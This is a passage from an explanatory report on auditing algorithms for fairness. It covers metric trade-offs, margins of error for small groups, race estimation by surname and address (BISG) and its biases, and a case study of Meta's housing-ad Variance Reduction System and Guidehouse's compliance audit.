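Here p is the base rate and PPV is the share of people flagged as high-risk who later have the outcome. FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom the score wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Chouldechova applies the formula to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, using Florida data in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, the FPR for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

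Some pairs of measures can be satisfied together despite the conflict. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity is compatible with equal PPV, provided the regulator accepts unequal false positive rates. But a provider that can choose the measure after seeing the results can often find one it passes, so the regulator should set the measure before the audit.

### Individual fairness

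Individual fairness compares similar people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it by the condition

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y. M(x) is the model's probability of each decision for x, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If the lender approves one applicant with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, then D is 0.3, and the model is fair to them only if d is at least 0.3.

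The difficulty is choosing the measure d. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to challenge. They expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They admit that justifying access to such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

Once someone has chosen the distance measure d, an auditor can check a single application without any data on the population. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate with a number ε. The model makes the same decision for everyone within distance ε of the applicant, so a larger ε means a stronger guarantee. Calculating ε requires the model's weights and the applicant's data, but not approval rates by group.

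This makes individual fairness attractive when group labels are missing, but it can miss the problem the regulator cares about. *FairProof* gives protected attributes a weight of zero in the distance and everything else a weight of one. The example lender's model ignores group membership, so changing an applicant's group never changes the decision. Its applicants could all receive good certificates while the approval gap remained 15 points, because the distance counts living in district Y as a legitimate difference between people. A regulator that disagreed could give the district a weight of zero too, and the model would then have to treat otherwise identical applicants from X and Y alike.

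### The margin of error

The lender's earlier audit set had 1,000 people from each group, but real groups are rarely so balanced. Suppose instead that 9,500 of 10,000 applicants belong to group A and 500 to group B, and that the approval rates are still 64% for group A and 49% for group B.

The standard error of the gap is √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 9,500 + 0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 500), or 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, so the gap is 15 points, give or take about 4.5. Group B contributes almost all of this uncertainty. Even with unlimited applicants from group A, the margin would still be 4.4 points.

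Statisticians normally calculate the interval for the ratio on a logarithmic scale. The measured ratio is 0.77, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.84. The auditor can therefore be confident that the model favours group A, but not that it fails the four-fifths rule.

This margin applies only if the certificate covers future applicants, because the 10,000 past applicants are then a sample. If the certificate covers only those 10,000, the auditor has counted everyone and the gap is exactly 15 points. Regulators usually care about future decisions, so they need the margin. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) notes that earlier research found that ordinary sampling fluctuation can reverse a verdict on fairness.

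### Small and intersecting groups

The margin widens as groups shrink. If the auditor divides group B by sex and three age bands, each of the six subgroups has about 83 people and a margin of about 11 points. A check by race or sex alone can also miss unfair treatment of these subgroups.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before their test can detect a disadvantage at the 5% significance level. When the model refuses half of all applicants, nine refusals in a group of ten are enough.

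Checking many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Auditors can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence for each group, but that makes small groups even harder to assess.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes reporting the "significant excess", the distance between zero and the nearer end of the interval. The lender's interval for the gap runs from 10.5 to 19.5 points, so its significant excess is 10.5 points. This score avoids false alarms, but it is zero for any group whose interval includes zero, however large the measured gap. A score of zero can therefore mean that the group is treated equally or that it has too few people for the audit to detect a gap. A certificate should list groups with too few people as unresolved, with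 their headcounts and the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), issued by New York City's consumer and worker protection agency, lets auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a selection rate's margin of error depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. With a million applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 19,000, whose selection rate has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. With 1,000 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of 30, whose margin could be 18 points.

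### Who bears the uncertainty

When the interval contains the threshold, the result depends on the pass rule. The table shows the result under three possible rules for the lender, which approved 245 of its 500 applicants from group B.

| Pass rule for a four-fifths ratio of 0.8 | Approvals needed in group B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail only if the whole 95% interval is below 0.8 | 233 | Pass |
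| Use the measured ratio and ignore the interval | 256 | Fail |
| Pass only if the whole 95% interval is at or above 0.8 | 278 | Fail |

Under the first rule, the regulator must show that the model is unfair. With this audit set, a model with a true ratio of 0.75 would pass about three times in four. Under the last rule, the provider must show that the model is fair, and a model with a true ratio of 0.85, which meets the standard, would fail about 70% of the time.

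Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issue a certificate whenever their test fails to find a disparity. This rewards providers for having little data. The lender's model would pass on the earlier audit set of 20 people from each group, because the interval for the gap, −15 to 45 points, includes zero. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) instead accepts a model only if the upper confidence bound on its unfairness is within the limit. This gives providers a reason to collect more data, but a small lender may be unable to collect enough.

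The provider should usually bear the burden, because it chooses the model and has the most influence over how much data there is. But it cannot make a small group larger, and failing a model because a group is small would wrongly suggest that the auditor had found discrimination.

A third verdict, "inconclusive", avoids this. Pitsiorlas and colleagues have the auditor test one person at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the model, or when the data runs out. They tried this on two models with equal-opportunity gaps of about 8 points, above the limit of 5. No run wrongly accepted either model, but 80% of the runs for one and 70% for the other were inconclusive, even with more than 3,000 people available.

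The regulator must then decide whether the provider may use the model while more data comes in. If its ratio stayed at 0.77, the lender would need about 2,100 applicants from group B, and proportionally more from group A, before the whole interval fell below 0.8. At 500 group B applicants a year, that would take more than four years, and by then the lender will probably have replaced the model.

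## Estimating the missing attribute from other data

The margins of error above apply only if the auditor knows each applicant's group. The example lender never asked applicants for their group, so its auditor has only surnames, addresses and decisions. The auditor can use surname and address as a proxy for the missing attribute, but this adds a kind of error that does not shrink as more people apply.

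In the United States, the usual way to estimate race from other data is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which began in health research around 2008. Regulators later adopted it for lending, and Meta has used it to check how it distributes housing advertisements.

### How BISG works

BISG starts from a Census Bureau table that gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname. It then updates those shares with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, using Bayes' rule:

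P(race | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | neighbourhood) ÷ P(race)

The symbol ∝ means the auditor calculates the right-hand side for each group, then scales the results to add up to 1. P(race) is the group's share of the national population. The other two terms both reflect how common the group is nationally, so multiplying them without dividing by P(race) would count that twice.

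The table works through one applicant. The surname and neighbourhood are invented, and the national shares come from the 2020 census.

| Group | People with this surname | Neighbourhood | US population | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 30% | 57.8% | 0.311 | 17% |
| Black | 33% | 55% | 12.1% | 1.500 | 81% |
| Hispanic | 2% | 10% | 18.7% | 0.011 | 1% |
| Asian | 1% | 2% | 5.9% | 0.003 | under 1% |
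| Everyone else | 4% | 3% | 5.5% | 0.022 | 1% |

The applicant is probably Black, even though most people with this surname are White, because Black people are 2.7 times as common among holders of the surname as in the country as a whole, and 4.5 times as common in the neighbourhood. If the applicant lived in a neighbourhood that was 85% White and 5% Black, the probability that they are Black would drop to about 13%.

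The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is not quite true. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives the example of Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans, whom the census groups as Asian but who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman that uses state voter files to find how often each surname occurs in each place.

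Rare surnames are a bigger practical problem. The latest surname table, released in April 2026, covers 156,620 surnames that at least 100 people reported in the 2020 census. About 10% of the population has a surname that isn't in the table, so BISG can use only their neighbourhood. In the Florida and North Carolina voter files, the surnames of 16–18% of Asian voters and 6–11% of White voters are missing from the table. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names, and the April 2026 release included the Census Bureau's first table of those.

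### Random errors hide part of the gap

An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. The threshold method assigns an applicant to a group if the probability is above some cutoff, such as 0.8, and drops applicants who don't reach it for any group. A common variant assigns everyone to their most likely group. The weighted method counts the applicant in the table as 0.81 of a Black applicant and 0.17 of a White one, and splits an approval in the same proportions.

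Labels are easier to explain, but some will be wrong. Let PPV_A be the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and PPV_B the equivalent for B. If the errors have nothing to do with the decision within each group, then:

- measured rate for A = PPV_A × true rate for A + (1 − PPV_A) × true rate for B
- measured rate for B = PPV_B × true rate for B + (1 − PPV_B) × true rate for A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

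measured gap = true gap × (PPV_A + PPV_B − 1)

Suppose the lender's auditor infers group membership with PPVs of 0.9 for group A and 0.7 for group B. The true approval rates are 64% and 49%, but the auditor measures 62.5% and 53.5%. The measured gap is 9 points instead of 15, and the four-fifths ratio is 0.86 instead of 0.77, so a model that should fail the 0.8 threshold passes. A larger sample of applicants would not correct this error and would make the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

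*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) derives the same shrinkage for people within a single area. The shrinkage occurs even if the probabilities used to assign the labels are exactly right, because an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to B has a 30% chance of not belonging.

PPVs this low are realistic. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) used BIFSG to label 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Of those labelled White, 86% were White, and of those labelled Black, 74% were Black. Among only Black and White voters, the figures were 89% and 77%. If labelling errors were random and occurred at these rates, the lender's 15-point gap would appear to be about 10 points, and the model would pass with a ratio of 0.84.

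An auditor who knew the PPVs could correct for the errors, in the first example by dividing the 9 points by 0.6. But measuring the PPVs requires applicants whose group is known, and PPVs from voter files may not hold for loan applicants. The correction also works only if the errors are random, which they usually are not.

### Errors tied to address can exaggerate the gap

BISG uses the applicant's address, and addresses also affect lending decisions, directly or through income. Suppose the example lender's auditor doesn't know applicants' surnames but knows that 73% of applicants from district X belong to group A and 78% of those from district Y belong to group B. With a cutoff of 0.5, the auditor labels everyone in X as A and everyone in Y as B.

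The measured approval rates are then those of the districts, 70% and 40%. The measured gap is 30 points, twice the true gap, whereas the formula for random errors predicts about 8 points. The formula fails because the members of A whom the auditor mislabels all live in Y, where the lender approves fewer people. The remaining members of A therefore have a higher approval rate than A as a whole, and the remaining members of B have a lower rate than B as a whole.

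Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out this effect in detail in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. In one example, there are two groups of 100 people. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the other, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but the threshold method gives 100.

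They found two sources of error. Differences in approval rates between neighbourhoods usually inflate the estimated gap, while differences between groups in the same neighbourhood can raise or lower it. In their second example, the lender approves the disadvantaged group at a rate 10 points higher than the other group in each neighbourhood. The disadvantaged group's overall approval rate is still 10 points lower, because more of its members live in the poor neighbourhood, but the method estimates a gap of 46 points.

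They then tested the methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' race. The data had no surnames, so they estimated race only from the racial make-up of each census tract. The threshold method overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a higher cutoff made this worse. The method also left out 6.5% of applicants at a cutoff of 0.5 and 63% at 0.9. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the estimated gap could be too high or too low. An auditor without race data cannot tell which cutoff is best, so a provider that chooses the cutoff has another way to influence its result.

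Xin and colleagues found that estimating race can either inflate or shrink measured differences in car insurance premiums. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when the researchers used reported race. Mislabelling by itself would have cut that difference to $1.71, but it rose to $3.42 with estimated race because the labelling errors and the premiums both followed geography. Estimated race still overstated the difference after adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood poverty, income and unemployment, giving $2.27 compared with $1.74 for reported race. For Hispanic voters, the unadjusted difference was slightly smaller with estimated race, at $3.32 compared with $3.55.

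So no simple rule, such as "estimated race understates discrimination", is safe. An auditor has to ask how the errors relate to the decision.

### What the weighted method misses

The weighted method gets the original lender exactly right. It assigns group A 73% of the 770 approvals in district X and 22% of the 360 in Y. That makes 640 approvals for A and 490 for B, and a gap of 15 points.

It succeeds because the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each district. Now suppose that the lender treats them differently:

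| | District X | District Y | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 of 800 approved | 100 of 200 approved | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Group B | 170 of 300 approved | 260 of 700 approved | 430 of 1,000 (43%) |

The true gap is 27 points, but the weighted method still gives 15 because the total number of approvals in each district hasn't changed. Its estimate excludes the part of the gap that arises between people in the same district, which is where a regulator would look first for direct discrimination.

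Chen and colleagues give the general formula. As the number of applicants grows, the error in a group's estimated approval rate approaches

−E[Cov(membership, approval | proxy)] ÷ P(membership)

The covariance measures whether members of the group do better or worse than other people with the same proxy, here the same surname and address. If they do neither, the error is zero. In the mortgage data, most people lived in tracts where White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so the weighted method understated the gap. This error is still easier to handle than the threshold method's, because it has only one source and the auditor may have some idea of its direction.

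A certifier who can see the model's inputs can also include all of them in the proxy. The proxy then determines the decision, so the covariance is zero and the weighted estimate is sound. But data that links race to all those inputs is hard to find, since the census tables cover only names and places.

The weighted method assumes that the decision is unrelated to race among people with the same name and address. BIRDiE, a correction developed by McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, instead assumes that the decision is unrelated to surname among people of the same race in the same area. This is more plausible for a lender whose model doesn't use surnames. When they tested BIRDiE on differences in party registration between racial groups in North Carolina, it cut the error by up to 84%.

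Marriage can also violate this assumption. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that Asian women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race differed politically from other Asian women, so BIRDiE nearly doubled the measured difference in party support between Asian men and women. The same problem would arise in lending if such women also differed in income or credit history.

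### Reporting every gap that fits the data

An auditor can avoid relying on these assumptions by reporting the full range of gaps that the records allow. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the true gap generally cannot be determined when one dataset has decisions and proxies and another has proxies and race. Without further assumptions, it can be determined only when the proxies perfectly predict either race or the decision for practically everyone.

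If a district has n applicants from two groups, a of them in group A, and the lender approved k applicants in total, then the number of approved applicants from A is at least the larger of 0 and a + k − n, and at most the smaller of a and k.

District X has 1,100 applicants, 800 of them from group A, and 770 approvals, so between 470 and 770 members of A got loans there. District Y has 900 applicants, 200 of them from A, and 360 approvals, so the number there is between 0 and 200. Across both districts, A's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 97%. B's rate falls from 66% to 16% as A's rises, so the gap lies between 19 points in B's favour and 81 points in A's.

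A better proxy narrows this range but can still leave it wide. Suppose surnames let the auditor be 95% sure of every applicant's group, and people with either kind of surname had the same approval rate within each district. The gap would then lie between about 7 and 27 points. The auditor would know that the model favours group A, but the four-fifths ratio could still be anything from 0.62 to 0.89.

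Kallus and colleagues got a similar result in a test on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. The ranges all contained the true gap, but they were wide and included zero. Surnames were again unavailable, so the test does not show how wide the range would be with full BISG. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data was a much stronger proxy, and the range showed the direction of a disparity affecting Asian patients.

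Kallus and colleagues regard any single estimate as fundamentally spurious, which seems too harsh for certification. The lower end of the lender's range is correct only if the lender approved every member of B in district X and no member of A in district Y, and an auditor who can test the model may be able to rule that out. Kallus and colleagues also show that the range narrows under a mild extra assumption, that people with similar incomes have similar outcomes. Still, a certificate that gives a single figure should state the assumption behind the figure and give the range without that assumption.

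### How accurate the estimates are now

Overall accuracy can be misleading. *STRATA* (2025) reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG on Florida voters, but the errors are concentrated in some groups. Dasanaike examined more than 38 million registered voters in the six states whose files record self-reported race. The table gives the share of each group that BIFSG classified correctly.

| Group | Women | Men |
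|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Married surnames account for much of the difference in BIFSG's accuracy between Asian and Hispanic women and men. Dasanaike studied women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women using their current surnames, and 50.6% and 40.1% using their earlier ones. A lender's audit that divides applicants by both race and sex would therefore be least reliable for some of the groups it most needs to check.

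These figures are shares of the true group, whereas a PPV is a share of the people given a label, so the two can differ a good deal. In Xin and colleagues' data, 74% of the voters labelled Black were Black, but only 65% of Black voters received that label, and most of the other Black voters were labelled White.

Newer methods mainly improve estimates for people with rare names. Dasanaike and Imai trained a model to recognise patterns in the spelling and origin of names, so that it can estimate race for surnames missing from the census table. For North Carolina voters with such surnames, BISG's estimate of the Hispanic share of a census tract was wrong by 12.2 percentage points on average. A version that used full names reduced this error to 3.0 points. Across all voters, the error fell only from 4.5 points to 4.0.

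Chasalow and colleagues developed ℓBISG, a method that doesn't need a census table of names. It starts from lists of typical surnames for each group, which a language model can write, and compares where people with similar names live against where each group lives. It performed about as well as BISG on American voters, and they also applied it to religious sects in Lebanon. The method could make estimation possible in European countries that have no official table of surnames by ethnicity, though the auditor would normally still need to know roughly where each group lives.

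They also measured how much accuracy is lost by using labels. When they assigned every Florida voter their most likely race, they overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Adding up the probabilities instead reduced those errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points, both understatements. An auditor that has the probabilities has little reason to use labels.

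### Regulators' use of estimated race

The CFPB used BISG for loans other than mortgages, for which lenders rarely have data on race. *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) describes the CFPB's version of the method and a test of it on mortgage applicants whose race was known. The CFPB also published its code so that lenders could repeat the calculation.

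By then it had used the method in a case against Ally Bank over the pricing of car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013. Cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science". Their criticism of its accuracy had some support, since two studies of mortgage data had found that estimated race overstated disparities. But later work on loan approvals, which Xin and colleagues also review, found that it understated them. The evidence supports checking how accurate the method is in each market.

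Insurance regulators have since taken up the idea in Colorado's draft testing rules and a New York circular letter, which both contemplate that insurers may infer race when they have not collected it. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination. Their evidence supports this advice, which would rule out certifying a model based on BISG labels alone when the result is near the threshold.

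### The objection to inferring race

Some people object to the estimation itself. A lender that runs BISG on its applicants ends up with a file of guesses about their race, which could leak or be used in lending decisions. Even wrong guesses can do harm, and the guesses put people into categories they did not choose. In the EU, the file may also fall under the ban on processing sensitive data.

The usual reply is that an audit needs only group totals, so it doesn't have to label each person correctly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates how common a group is in a set of people. If an auditor learned that group A made up about 57% of the lender's approved applicants and 41% of its rejected ones, it could calculate the 15-point gap from those shares and the numbers of approvals and rejections.

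This reply answers only part of the objection, because most methods still calculate something about each person, even if the auditor keeps the estimates from the lender's staff and deletes them after adding them up. Using only the racial make-up of each district would avoid that, but it is a much weaker proxy. However, if nobody estimates race, applicants who face indirect discrimination are left with no evidence of it. The case for estimation is strongest when nobody can ask applicants directly. When someone can, the applicants' own answers avoid the guesswork and most of the objection.

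## Meta's housing advertisements: a check based on estimated race

Meta agreed in 2022 to let an outside auditor check how evenly it delivered housing advertisements to different groups. Meta had no record of its users' race, so the check relied on estimates from BISG, the method based on surname and address. The regulator was the US Department of Justice, and the auditor was Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Neither saw any individual user's actual or estimated race.

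### The lawsuit and the settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in advertisements for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under the act. The department alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected attributes, and that its tool for finding users similar to an advertiser's existing audience relied partly on those attributes. It also objected to the delivery algorithm, which chooses which of the targeted users see an advertisement. An advertiser could therefore target everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group.

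The two sides settled the same day. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to stop using the similar-audience tool for housing and to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct delivery. The agreement would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets for the VRS. They did so in January 2023, in a deal that extended court oversight to June 27, 2026.

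### How the system changes delivery

Whenever Meta has space for an advertisement, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for each advertisement's score:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

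Meta usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. As a housing advertisement runs, the VRS compares the makeup of the group that has seen it with that of the group that could have seen it. It then raises or lowers the bid for each new user to make the two groups more alike.

The part of the system that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the audience, but not the user's race or sex. From these inputs it predicts which adjustment will help. Presumably this works only because the summary contains proxies for race and sex.

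### Variance and coverage

Variance is the distance between an advertisement's eligible audience and its actual audience. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the previous 30 days. Meta weights each of them by the number of advertisements they saw. Meta measures the actual audience in impressions, counting one each time the advertisement appeared on someone's screen.

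variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

Here is an invented example using the settlement's four racial categories:

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of impressions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56% | 64% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 19% | 16% | 3 |
| Black | 13% | 9% | 4 |
| Other | 12% | 11% | 1 |

The differences add up to 16 points, and the variance is half of that, 8%. Meta would have to move 8 of every 100 impressions to another group to match the eligible audience.

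Coverage is the share of advertisements whose variance is within a limit. The parties chose limits of 10% and 5%, and this advertisement would meet the first but not the second.

A 10% limit allows large relative shortfalls for small groups. In the example, Black users received 69% of the impressions that their share of the eligible audience would imply, and White users received 114%, a ratio of 0.61, well below four-fifths. If Black users made up 10% of an eligible audience, an advertisement could reach none of them and still meet the limit. The "Other" category also combines Asian users with everyone else outside the first three groups, so the check can miss a shortfall among Asian users.

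### Who saw what

| Party | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Users' surnames, estimated locations and self-reported sex, and a count of impressions | Any record of users' race |
| Guidehouse | Totals for each housing advertisement, by sex and estimated race | Data on individual users, costs, and the racial totals before Meta added noise |
| Justice Department | Meta's reports, Guidehouse's findings and, on request, the data Meta gave Guidehouse | The same things Guidehouse lacked |
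| Advertisers | Ordinary reports on their campaigns | Any information about how the VRS changed their bids |

Meta assigned a user to a racial group when BISG gave that group a probability of at least 50%. It then used a technique called differential privacy, adding random noise to each group's totals to stop anyone from using them to work out an individual's estimated race. Imana and colleagues question the need for this, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run BISG themselves. They also criticise Meta for not disclosing how strong the noise is, although according to Guidehouse's reports, the January 2023 agreement on targets defines the settings.

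Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and paid its fees, with the department's consent. The settlement excluded any firm that had already worked for either side on the case. It let the reviewer request any information it considered necessary, and the court would settle disputes. If Meta missed its targets in one four-month period, it had to explain why and describe a remedy. After two misses in a row, either side could have started a formal dispute, which could end in court.

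### What Guidehouse found

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published on October 30, covers May to August 2024. The table gives its results for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Attribute | Variance limit | Required coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
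| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Meta also met every target for the wider set of advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to the last decimal place, but Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta had supplied. The match therefore rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic but doesn't show that the totals were right.

To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented 10 million users, each with a surname, a postal area and a sex, and matched them with 10,000 invented advertisements. Meta ran this data through its own process 30 times, and Guidehouse ran it through its own version. The two versions' average counts of users in each racial group differed by about 0.02% at most. This is good evidence that Meta had programmed BISG correctly, provided that it used the same code for its real reports. The test did not check BISG's estimates against people's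 actual race.

### The six observations

Guidehouse included six observations with its result. The table shows how each affects coverage by estimated race for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. Meta had exceeded its targets by 7.8 percentage points at the 5% limit and 4.5 at the 10% limit.

| Observation | Data tested | Change at 5% limit (points) | Change at 10% limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
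| Meta's samples of eligible users looked random | Synthetic | No bias found | No bias found |
| A sample can give a different result from the full audience | Synthetic | −0.6 | +0.02 |
| Noise can change coverage | Synthetic | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Coverage depends on the BISG cutoff (60% instead of 50%) | Synthetic | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Some samples were too small | Real | None | None |
| Meta left out some impressions because it could not determine race or sex | Real | −0.1 | −0.2 |

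None of these effects is large enough to turn the 2024 pass into a failure. The evidence is strongest for the last two, because Guidehouse assumed the worst case, in which every affected advertisement exceeded both limits. With both problems combined, coverage was still 68.7% and 85.3%.

However, Guidehouse was lenient about sample size. It considered 385 users enough because that gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points on a group's share. But the stricter variance limit is also 5 points, so a sample of 385 cannot reliably show whether an advertisement meets it. Meta's usual target of 6,000 users reduces the margin to about 1.3 points.

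The effect of noise is harder to determine. In the synthetic data for Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), noise reduced coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. Nearly a third of the synthetic advertisements had a variance within one point of the limit, so a little noise could push them over it. In the 2024 synthetic data, noise slightly increased coverage. Guidehouse concluded that noise probably lowered Meta's real score, because more real advertisements were just below each limit than just above it. That conclusion is reasonable, but Guidehouse could see this pattern only in figures that already contained the noise.

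Noise also makes the method unsuitable for judging a single advertisement. One synthetic advertisement had a measured variance of 3.1% in one run and 14.1% in another on identical data, so it could have met both limits or failed both by chance.

Of these observations, the one about the BISG cutoff is the most likely to have affected whether Meta met its targets in a year with smaller margins. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), dated March 1, covers September to December 2023, when the targets had just risen to their final level. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, coverage by estimated race at the 5% limit was 58.8%, 2.0 points above the target. In the later synthetic test, raising the cutoff from 50% to 60% lowered the equivalent figure by 1.9 points. Guidehouse defended the 50% cutoff as standard practice, which is a fair reason to accept it but doesn't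 show that it is accurate for Meta's users.

A sampling fault further weakened the late 2023 result. About 10% of the samples Meta checked contained fewer than three-quarters of the users it had requested. Guidehouse had sampling data for only about the last five weeks of the four-month period, but it extrapolated to the rest and still found that Meta had passed.

### What the totals could not show

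Using Meta's figures and estimated race, Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the agreed targets, but not that the advertisements reached people of different races evenly.

Labelling errors can hide a real difference. Suppose an advertisement's eligible audience is half group A and half group B, but 62% of its impressions go to A. The variance is 12%, above the 10% limit. If BISG correctly labels 90% of A's members and 70% of B's, and the errors are unrelated to who sees the advertisement, A appears to make up 60% of the eligible audience and receive about 67% of the impressions. The measured variance is about 7%, so the advertisement passes.

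The bias could also be in the opposite direction if both the errors in estimated race and the delivery of ads vary by neighbourhood, as the earlier lending examples showed. Meta used the same estimates to steer the VRS and to measure its success, so a mistake in them might never show up as a missed target. Guidehouse could have estimated the error rates from state voter files that record race, though voters may differ from Meta's users.

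The measure has other gaps. Variance counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that if the eligible audience were evenly split by sex, an algorithm could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance by sex would be zero. Variance also takes the advertiser's targeting as given, so it cannot detect bias in who was eligible.

Coverage counts every advertisement equally, however many people saw it. For estimated race, the target allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta and found that the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore have met its target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did. In mid-2024, advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly higher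 coverage than the wider set, but that comparison could easily miss a problem confined to the largest campaigns. Guidehouse had the number of impressions for each advertisement, so it could have reported coverage by size.

### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with the VRS and one without, at $20 each for 24 hours. They switched the VRS on by labelling an advertisement as housing. Meta can reject housing advertisements that lack the label, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

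Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advertisement, but it reports which local media market they live in. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to build audiences with Black voters from some markets and White voters from the others, so the location of each impression indicated the viewer's race. Unlike Guidehouse, they could measure delivery by race without BISG.

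In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. It fell below 5% in 15 of them. This is the best public evidence that the VRS changes who sees an advertisement, not just Meta's estimates of who sees it.

The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the VRS. This weakens the test, because those advertisements would be close to their own average if the VRS delivered them consistently. However, they also checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts, and the matched audience was 43% Black, almost the same as the 42% they had assumed.

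Advertisements that used the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement, so the audience became more balanced without either group gaining. The paired advertisements ran on separate audiences to avoid competing with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers may explain some of these results. Guidehouse received no data on costs, so it could not have noticed the problem.

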